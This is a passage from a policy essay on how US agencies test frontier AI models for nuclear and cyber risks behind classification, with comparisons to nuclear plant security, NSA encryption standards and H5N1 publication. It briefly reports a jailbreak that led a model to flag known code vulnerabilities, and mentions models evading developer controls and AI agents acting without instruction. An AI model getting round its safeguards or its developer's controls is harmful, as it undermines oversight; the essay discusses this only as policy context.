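|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the developer lacks | Strong on nuclear weapons, weaker on chemical and biological ones | Probably strong on cyber attack | Unclear, since Commerce published no evidence |
| Its own access to the model | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement, for up to 30 days | Yes, before release |
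| Interests that differ from the developer's | Largely, on nuclear weapons | Mixed, since NSA wants to use the models | Mixed, since the administration was in a dispute with the developer |
| Power over the outcome | None | Over the label, but not the release | Yes, within hours |
| Reasons others can test | Very few | None published | Almost none |

### Advice, and no threshold known to have moved

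Developers' public frameworks and system cards contain no known case of government evidence changing a nuclear, chemical or biological threshold. In the nearest examples, NNSA's findings shaped a filter for Claude rather than a threshold, and CAISI's tests led to "product improvements" that nobody has described. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, but didn't credit a government finding.

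How much this silence proves depends on how likely a developer was to speak up. Suppose there was a 50% chance that government evidence had moved at least one threshold, and a 30% chance that the developer would have said so if it had. Silence then lowers the probability that a threshold moved from 50% to about 41%. With an 80% chance of disclosure, the probability would fall to about 17%. The lower disclosure rate seems more realistic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's original testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

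A developer could show that classified advice had changed a threshold by publishing a sentence such as "We lowered this threshold after a classified evaluation." This would reveal almost nothing about weapons, though readers would learn that the evaluation had found something. Until a developer publishes such a statement, the government's advice deserves credit for better safeguards but not for different thresholds.

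The companies seem to value the advice. When Microsoft agreed to let CAISI test its models, its responsible AI chief, Natasha Crampton, said the centre added "technical, scientific and national security expertise" to the company's own testing. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, also quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who said the centre lacks the staff and computing power of the big companies. That makes it harder for the centre to tell a company that it has misjudged its own model, because the objection would rest on a smaller test and the centre could not force the company to act on it.

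### The secret cyber threshold

The government does set one threshold itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it described as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity and declined to release publicly. According to Gold, the alarm that followed helped push the White House towards reviewing new models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

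1. Agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level.
3. NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, and the Pentagon.
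4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Developers can decline to take part at any point. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a new model.

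The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, so the government may in practice have longer before the public gets it. That time still has to cover a lot of work. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* includes a warning from their colleague Theo Bearman that outside testers at AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they were given. He wants the framework to specify what a developer must do about a bad finding before releasing the model.

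NSA's threshold is unusual because the order doesn't say what safeguards a developer must adopt when a model crosses it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies commit them to particular safeguards when a model crosses their thresholds, whereas crossing NSA's means that the government may ask to see the model. NSA could find that a model is extraordinarily good at breaking into networks and tell the developer, and the developer could still release it on schedule.

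Officials finished the framework in early August but don't plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives some of its reported terms. The framework covers state-of-the-art closed models that present national security risks, although a person familiar with the White House briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies will review the models, which companies should submit as close to launch as possible.

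Testing a nearly finished model makes sense, since an early version may be weaker than the one people will use. But testers would also need a version that doesn't refuse their requests, and the order doesn't guarantee one.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Nolan points out that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Open-weight models are also the only ones that nobody can recall after a bad result. The framework may also exclude models that a company builds only for its own use. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, a think tank, wants NSA to include them because companies use their strongest models internally first, sometimes long before release.

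### Why the order stops at cyber

The order limits the tests to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could escape coverage. Bearman argues that the designation should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, so that the government learns of a danger before it materialises.

Part of the explanation is that a cyber model caused the alarm. The framework's design also suits cyber risks unusually well. If a bank or a water company gets a powerful model a month before everyone else, it can use that month to find and fix security holes in its software, and the fixes still work after the public release. Early access to a model that can help design a nuclear weapon doesn't offer this benefit, because defenders have no equivalent way to protect against a bomb. Biology is somewhere in between, since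 defenders could use a model to work on vaccines or detection, but a month is a short time for either.

A secret threshold would transfer easily to weapons, though the early access part of the framework wouldn't transfer well. NNSA could choose the level of nuclear ability at which a model counts as dangerous. Its experts have a far bigger advantage over developers than NSA's do, because AI companies employ plenty of good hackers and hardly any bomb designers. Section 3 doesn't name the Energy Department among the agencies that run the process, though those agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate".

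On 5 June, three days after creating the cyber threshold, President Trump issued the memorandum that rescinded the 2024 order to test models for nuclear risks. The government thus gave up its public duty on nuclear risk, which developers know least about, just after taking on a public role in cyber, where they know a great deal.

### An agency that wants the models too

The NSA both writes the standard and applies it, so only the people who chose a threshold are in a position to notice that it was chosen badly. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors for this reason.

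The order may spread the work a little more widely than this suggests. It directs several agencies to "determine the threshold", then adds that "such a determination" belongs to NSA's director. That phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. Rosen and O'Brien read the order as setting up a joint process in which Treasury, NSA and CISA lead the work on the threshold and NSA's director then decides which models meet it. On that reading, another agency could object to a bad threshold before anyone applied it, but nobody outside government would know whether it had.

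The law firm Ropes & Gray also warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will count, which makes planning a release difficult. Nor, the firm says, will there be "notice and comment", the usual process in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider public objections. It expects foreign developers to hesitate before handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

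NSA has a good case for doing the job anyway. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that it identified vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner, citing NSA's director, had said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but an unnamed official told AP that finding a vulnerability doesn't mean the model could exploit it that quickly. Either way, the systems' owners learned something about the hazard that Anthropic couldn't have learned from its own practice targets, and that a civilian agency couldn't easily learn either.

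Independence is the harder condition for NSA to meet. In late August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency was by then taking a central role in the voluntary testing programme. But NSA also wants to acquire and use the newest systems faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Access could mean testing an unreleased model, running one inside a government system, or using one to probe classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which developers had agreed to any of these.

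An agency that is both a tester and a customer of a model might judge its hacking ability very accurately, since both roles require the same knowledge. But being a customer could bias the agency's decision in either direction, and the score behind that decision is secret.

Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a rival scheme, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would help with the reasons and the interests, but it would have to get most of the secret knowledge from NSA and might end up relying on NSA much as CAISI relies on developers.

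### The June directive

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order on voluntary testing, the government showed that it could also compel developers. Anthropic received a letter that day from the Commerce Department about Fable 5, which the company had released to the public days earlier, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected organisations.

The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says the main legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

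Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. It found a report it believed was the basis for the directive. In the report, someone had asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

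Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that applied this standard consistently would stop almost every new release. Anthropic didn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so under a statute, through a process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

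More than 100 security experts and industry leaders then asked the administration to lift the directive. In a letter quoted by AP, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". If an attacker can get much the same help elsewhere, the models give him little uplift, and withdrawing them does little to stop him while depriving defenders of a useful tool. Some signatories worked at companies that use such models for their own defence, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's boast in April that Mythos was far ahead, though rivals could have closed some of the gap in two months.

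The dispute ended in two steps. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His reason, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

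NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what had changed technically. Anthropic may have fixed a serious weakness, or it may have promised to keep doing what it already did and the department took the chance to back down. Outsiders can't tell which, so the outcome is poor evidence about whether the directive was right.

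The episode also doesn't show that secret knowledge corrected a developer's judgement. The known warning came from a private company, which NDTV Profit, citing CNN, names as Amazon. Amazon also sells access to Claude. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and hadn't publicly objected then. Anthropic says this testing took thousands of hours across all the testers. The government may have had better evidence that it didn't disclose, in which case Anthropic spent those weeks arguing against a weaker case than the one the government had.

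Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a partial account in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he refused to say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments, but didn't say what CAISI had found.

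Kessler also explained that this kind of letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. There had been no interagency review. Skipping that approval lets Commerce act the same evening, which would matter a great deal in a real emergency. But if Commerce one day used the same power over a model's nuclear abilities, nothing in the procedure would guarantee that anyone at NNSA, which has the best knowledge of the subject, had looked at the evidence first.

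An export control is also a strange remedy for a jailbreak, because Americans can use a jailbreak just as well as foreigners can. The directive protected against Americans only because Anthropic had no practical way to comply without a shutdown. A developer that could check its users' nationality would have complied and left the jailbreak available to US citizens in the country.

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. There is no public evidence that this influenced the directive. But because the letter gave no reasons, the company cannot rule out that influence, nor can the department disprove it.

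The episode has changed what it means for companies to cooperate voluntarily. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, apparently without the government having to send a letter, but warned that this shouldn't become the long-term default. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds a lot like the licensing that the executive order disclaims. This doesn't legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer applies only to its own section and Lutnick was using a different law.

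Gaining more influence over developers may not get the government more information from them. A company that fears another directive has a reason to submit its model early, so that the government raises any problem before the launch. But it also has a reason to volunteer less about the model's weaknesses, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts when a subordinate expects his superior to overrule him.

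### The design basis threat

The United States has decades of experience with a mandatory standard based on secret evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides how strong an attack a civilian nuclear plant must withstand, including the number of attackers, their weapons and the size of any vehicle bomb. It keeps the details of this "design basis threat" from the public. Plant owners must pay for the guards and barriers needed to meet the standard, so adding weapons to it raises their costs.

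The NRC does well on most of the conditions for a counterweight. It sees intelligence that plant owners don't, tests their defences with mock attacks, and can penalise owners that fail to comply. If it still shifted the design basis threat towards what the industry wanted, that would suggest formal authority is not enough.

After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC's threat assessment staff drafted a tougher standard based on what terrorists had shown they could do. They then asked outside parties for comments, including the nuclear industry, which objected to some of the proposals, such as the inclusion of certain weapons. The version the NRC approved in April 2003 was much more demanding than the old standard, and the number of attackers was broadly what the staff had first recommended. But the staff had changed some of their other recommendations after hearing from the industry.

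The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these changes in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). It found the process generally logical and well defined, but said the way the NRC had gathered comments made it look as if the agency had based changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than on what the threat required. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence.

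Both accounts fit the same facts. Suppose a draft lists ten weapons, the industry objects to three, and the final version drops exactly those three. An entirely honest review could produce that match, even though it looks damning because removing three weapons at random would produce it only 1 time in 120. The objections would have led the staff to recheck those three weapons and not the other seven, and the staff would have dropped all three if the evidence for them turned out to be thin. Only the intelligence, which was secret, could show which account was true.

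GAO didn't conclude that the industry had dictated the result. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for deciding what the threat should include. Both recommendations were meant to separate the question of what attackers could do from the question of how much of it a private company should have to defend against. The second question is legitimate, since the state can deal with some attackers that private guards can't. But if an agency presents its answer to the second question as an answer to the first, a compromise about cost looks like a finding about what terrorists can do.

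The same thing could happen with AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's framework for covered models before it was finished, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House had good reason to ask them, since they know how long testing takes and how to move a model safely. It isn't known whether they also commented on the threshold. If they did, and the NSA then raised the threshold, the agency could say that further analysis had justified the change, and nobody outside could test that claim.

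AI developers would also have more influence over the technical evidence than plant owners had. A developer knows more about its model than the government does, whereas the nuclear industry couldn't claim to know more about terrorists than the intelligence agencies did. NSA will therefore receive a developer's expert comments and its self-interested ones together. NSA could protect itself by recording its proposed threshold, with reasons, before it asks for comments. Someone with clearance could then at least trace any later change.

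### Bills to make testing mandatory

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would give the Energy Department, NNSA's parent, a compulsory role. The department would have 90 days to set up a programme offering "standardized and classified testing" of advanced AI systems, according to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting the bill's requirements for developers, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

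This would bring much of the needed knowledge, access and power together in one department, which no current arrangement does. But the department's power may be narrower than it first looks, because developers' main duty seems to be to take part in the programme and hand over what the department asks for. A developer could then do both, get an alarming result and still be free to release the model unless someone else intervened.

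As of June 2026, the bill had not moved past its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their AI bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

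Most of the competing proposals give the work to the Commerce Department:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have a new under secretary license independent organisations to assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".
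- Senator Amy Klobuchar has been working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible. Developers would have to work with government experts to test their models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.
- Klobuchar was also negotiating with the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz over a power for the commerce secretary to send in government auditors. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, gave the measure long odds, partly because President Trump had suggested that existing law was enough.

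By October one bill had much more specific terms, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays reports from Reuters and Politico. Developers would have to test their leading models and accept independent assessments. They could pay the assessors, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An assessor who found an immediate danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model, but no agency could halt it on its own.

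The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. This threshold is based on harm rather than capability, so it would be hard to meet with a test score. The government would have to show that someone was likely to use the model to cause such harm soon, which usually requires intelligence about particular people and groups.

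The danger would also have to come from biological weapons, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. Mehr News doesn't include nuclear weapons in its account of the list. If the list is complete, the bill would let the government go to court over risks that private testers can already examine fairly well. It would leave nuclear risk, where the government's own knowledge is hardest to replace, to the Atomic Energy Act and voluntary agreements.

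## What clearance keeps out of the published reasons

Outsiders can check a threshold decision only if they can see the reasons for it. When the evidence comes from a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, some of it is secret, mainly the test questions and the grading of the answers. An agency could safely publish much of the rest. In 2026 the US government also withheld a good deal of unclassified information.

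### Five elements, three sets of tests

The feared harm is the easiest part of the reasons to publish. The public already knows that NNSA worries about people building nuclear weapons, so the agency reveals no secrets by saying that it tests AI models for that risk.

The kind of uplift that counts is harder to describe publicly. An agency could say that it worries about significant help for someone with a physics degree. But if it named the step where such help would matter most, it would show weapon builders where to concentrate, so it often can't publish a description specific enough to be useful.

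An agency can publish the conditions of a test, such as the version of the model, whether the safeguards were off, and how many specialists took part and for how long, because these details don't reveal how a weapon works. The questions, the model's answers and the grades might reveal that.

Publishing a cut-off such as "70% of the questions" gives away little, though readers who can't see the questions won't learn much from it. It is useful mainly because the agency couldn't then quietly raise the cut-off to 85%. Naming the models that have passed the cut-off is more sensitive, because an attacker would then know which one to use. The agency could wait to name them until the developer has added safeguards.

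An agency can nearly always publish the consequences of a model crossing the threshold, except for details of how a filter works. Users notice anyway when a model starts refusing their questions.

| Element | Can an agency publish it? | NNSA's nuclear tests | CAISI's tests | NSA's cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Yes | Public | Public | Public |
| Uplift that counts | In general terms | Not public | No set level, but a draft on measuring uplift is public | Not public |
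| Measurement | The conditions, but not always the questions, answers or grades | Setting and rough duration public, the rest secret | General methods public, model assessments withheld since June 2026 | Secret |
| Cut-off | Usually | None known | None known | Secret |
| What follows | Nearly always | A filter, which Anthropic has described | Product improvements, which nobody has described | Up to 30 days' early access for the government |

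NNSA could publish much more than it does. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic gives an accuracy figure for the filter but no score for any Claude model. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic said explicitly that it didn't publish NNSA's results and that, to protect nuclear information, NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that outside testers' contributions are "described in the relevant sections of this system card", but the contents page lists no nuclear section where a result from NNSA might go.

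CAISI has shown that a government tester can be more open. In November 2024, under its old name, it published a joint report with the British institute on their pre-release tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report covered biology as well as cyber abilities and software development, and it explained the methods, so an outside biologist could read it and object.

### How errors survive

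Test questions need checking because they contain errors more often than one might expect. In 2024, researchers led by Aryo Gema re-examined part of MMLU, a general knowledge test that developers had used for years to compare models, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they looked at. They could find the errors because anyone can download the questions.

A weapons laboratory would presumably take more care, but it has far fewer people to catch its mistakes. Suppose each outside reader of a public test has a 2% chance of noticing a particular error. With 200 readers, the chance that at least one notices is about 98%. Now suppose only five people have clearance to review a secret test, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the error, ten times that of an outside reader. The chance that all five miss it is still about one in three, and it is higher if they trained together and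 share the same assumptions.

The people most likely to notice some mistakes tend to lack clearance. If a tester accidentally gave a model too little room to work through a long calculation, an engineer at the developer might spot the problem within minutes from a transcript, but she can't read it because it contains a classified question. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) raises a similar worry about the NSA benchmark. Companies will presumably learn how their own models score, but their uncleared staff may not.

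The Energy Department's "no comment" policy also lets errors outside the test survive. People with access to classified information may not confirm or deny what others publish about it, even when a claim is wrong. The policy makes sense because if officials denied only false claims, their silence would confirm the true ones. The government faced this problem in 1979, when its lawsuit against *The Progressive* revealed that Howard Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb was at least partly right.

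Classification lets false claims go uncorrected. If a widely read paper names the wrong step as the main barrier to building a bomb, developers may base their thresholds on that step, and the physicists who know the claim is wrong can't say so publicly. NNSA can guide one company in private, as it did with the list of warning signs, but the others will keep relying on the paper.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US government records, doesn't help much. It exempts properly classified information, information that another law protects, such as Restricted Data, and companies' confidential commercial information. An agency may sometimes refuse to say whether it has any records. Hickok complains that Executive Order 14409 leaves no way to get the benchmark or its results through such requests, although these older exemptions would probably block the requests whatever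 the order said. The order also requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the GAO, the auditor that found the weakness in how the nuclear regulator consulted industry.

A requester can take a refusal to court, where the judge may read the records in private. But judges give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation of the danger of releasing them, and few would feel qualified to overrule a weapons expert.

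A 1953 Supreme Court case shows how deference to the government can hide a mistake. After a US Air Force bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The government refused, saying its release would harm national security, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000, the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. An appeals court later rejected the families' claim of fraud because details of the aircraft itself could have been sensitive at the time. The government may have acted in good faith, but its secrecy kept evidence of negligence from the families for half a century.

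### What secrecy protects

There is a good case for some of this secrecy. A set of nuclear test questions is partly a list of the problems a weapon builder has to solve, and the grading guide contains the solutions. Hickok accepts that keeping a cyberattack benchmark secret stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Attackers who knew which ways of breaking into a network a test covered would look for others.

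An agency also can't recall a grading guide once it is on the internet, but it can still release something it has kept secret for too long. Officials therefore have good reason to wait when they aren't sure how dangerous a detail is.

Published questions also become less useful as a test once developers can train on them, which is why Scale keeps the DualChem questions private.

These arguments for secrecy are strong for the questions, answers and grades, but much weaker for the conditions of a test. An adversary gains almost nothing from learning that eight specialists tested a model for three weeks with its safeguards off, but that information would greatly help an outside reader judge how far to trust the result.

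### Withheld, but not classified

The White House finished its framework for testing covered frontier models by the start of August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework isn't. The White House still wouldn't release the framework, or say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

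The framework was still unpublished by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive". His statement doesn't show whether NSA designated Astra a covered model or whether the review changed anything. Companies can also choose to mention only the reviews that went well.

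The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the White House to publish the framework, and so has a coalition of groups from the left and the right. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules, while most open-source developers didn't get a preview. A small developer planning a release can't tell how long a review would take. No outlet appears to have reported the framework's publication by early December.

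Since the framework isn't classified, the exemption for classified records shouldn't cover it, and a freedom of information request might have a chance. The government could still claim other exemptions, and these requests often take months or years.

The government has also stopped CAISI from publishing some of its work. In June, a *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people who said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing.

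The administration doesn't seem to have confirmed the instruction publicly, but later reports are consistent with it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave the same account in July. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why.

The AP's wording is slightly too broad, because the centre has continued to publish guidance. In October it joined NSA and CISA in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). In November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The centre still publishes general methods but apparently not its findings about particular models,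 so the draft may help readers understand how to measure uplift without telling them whether any current model provides it.

The June instruction was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order. They finished the framework in August, but the assessments had not returned by November. Classification doesn't explain the halt well either, since the centre's remit is to lead unclassified testing. Some unclassified findings are sensitive, and a report that a model can break into hospital networks should probably wait until the hospitals have fixed the problem, but that doesn't justify withholding every report.

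Outsiders could challenge specifics in the centre's earlier reports. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that they trailed American models on performance, cost and security. Critics who thought the report served the administration's trade policy could point to the tests and comparisons they considered unfair.

Outsiders had no published assessment to consult when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose controls. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's claim to Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. A published assessment would at least show whether the centre had found a danger that justified the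 controls.

System cards can't fill this gap. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for the Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, the American centre. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings privately.

Two former officials told the AP that White House officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think the change could bring the centre more prominence and money. If the findings remain unpublished, outsiders will have little chance of noticing any alterations.

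### Two unexplained encryption standards

The NSA has asked for this sort of trust before. It has twice shaped a public encryption standard without explaining its technical choices, and the two results were very different.

In 1977, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed with advice from the NSA, to protect unclassified data. DES scrambles data partly by using eight tables, called S-boxes, which replace one short string of bits with another. IBM and the NSA kept secret their reasons for choosing the numbers in the tables. In 1976, researchers at Stanford found unexplained patterns in the tables and warned of a possible trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let someone who knew about it read the messages.

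In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which compares what a cipher does to pairs of slightly different messages. It easily broke several ciphers, but the DES tables were unusually good at resisting it. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After talking to NSA, the team had kept this quiet because explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

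According to a declassified NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the tables, though it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement. The history also records that NSA tried to shorten the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. NSA wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 64 to 56 made a full search 256 times as fast. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days.

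The critics were wrong about the tables because they couldn't check them without knowing the secret reasons behind them. They were right about the key, which they could check with arithmetic.

The second standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method of generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. NSA promoted it, and NIST published it in 2006 as one of four recommended methods. It relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the standard didn't properly explain where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number, an eavesdropper could predict later output after seeing about 32 bytes. They didn't accuse NSA of keeping such a number, and nobody could have proved it from the points alone.

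In September 2013, newspapers used documents Edward Snowden had leaked to report that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST promptly advised people to stop using the method and dropped it from its draft recommendations in 2014. NSA has never publicly admitted planting a trapdoor, but many cryptographers believe it did.

At first, outsiders had little basis for telling whether the DES tables or Dual_EC_DRBG was harmful. In both cases NSA had influenced a standard, independent researchers had found something suspicious in it, and the agency had not explained itself. If NSA stays silent about good and bad choices alike, its silence is not evidence of either. It took well over a decade of independent research to vindicate the DES tables, and a leak to discredit Dual_EC_DRBG.

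Both standards were public, so researchers could at least study them. The tests and cut-off in NSA's benchmark for AI models are secret, so even researchers as capable as Biham or Shumow couldn't examine them.

Encryption also provides a current example. On 2 December 2026, NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. They added that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

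Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presents this as the NSA disagreeing with the rest of the government. Both messages could be right, since an adversary can record military traffic now and decrypt it years later, when some of it will still be secret. Outsiders would need details of the discoveries to tell whether the disagreement is real. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the AI companies repeated the reassuring assessment the next day, but it gives no reasons for the assessment.

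### A vote after a classified briefing

In 2012, a classified briefing preceded a decision about whether to publish research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether journals should print the results. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work.

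The board met again at the end of March 2012. It read revised versions of both papers, heard from the researchers and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the methods and results of Fouchier's paper after some rewriting. Both papers were in print within three months.

The board said publicly that the revised papers didn't appear to enable immediate misuse, and that knowing about the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. But it couldn't publish what it had heard in the classified briefing, so outsiders can't tell how much the briefing mattered. Any virologist could check the decision by reading the revised papers, unless it was the briefing that changed the members' minds, in which case only someone with clearance could check it.

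One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the government that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted and that the classified briefing had been close to useless. He couldn't describe the briefing's contents, so readers of his letter couldn't judge whether he was right.

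## How people without clearance can check a classified judgement

Readers of Osterholm's letter could only choose whom to believe about a secret briefing. Most people who want to check a classified test of an AI model will be in the same position, because they will never see the questions or grades. But they can still learn something from a cleared outsider's report, an honest account of the method, or their own tests of the model.

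### Five experts and a secret cipher

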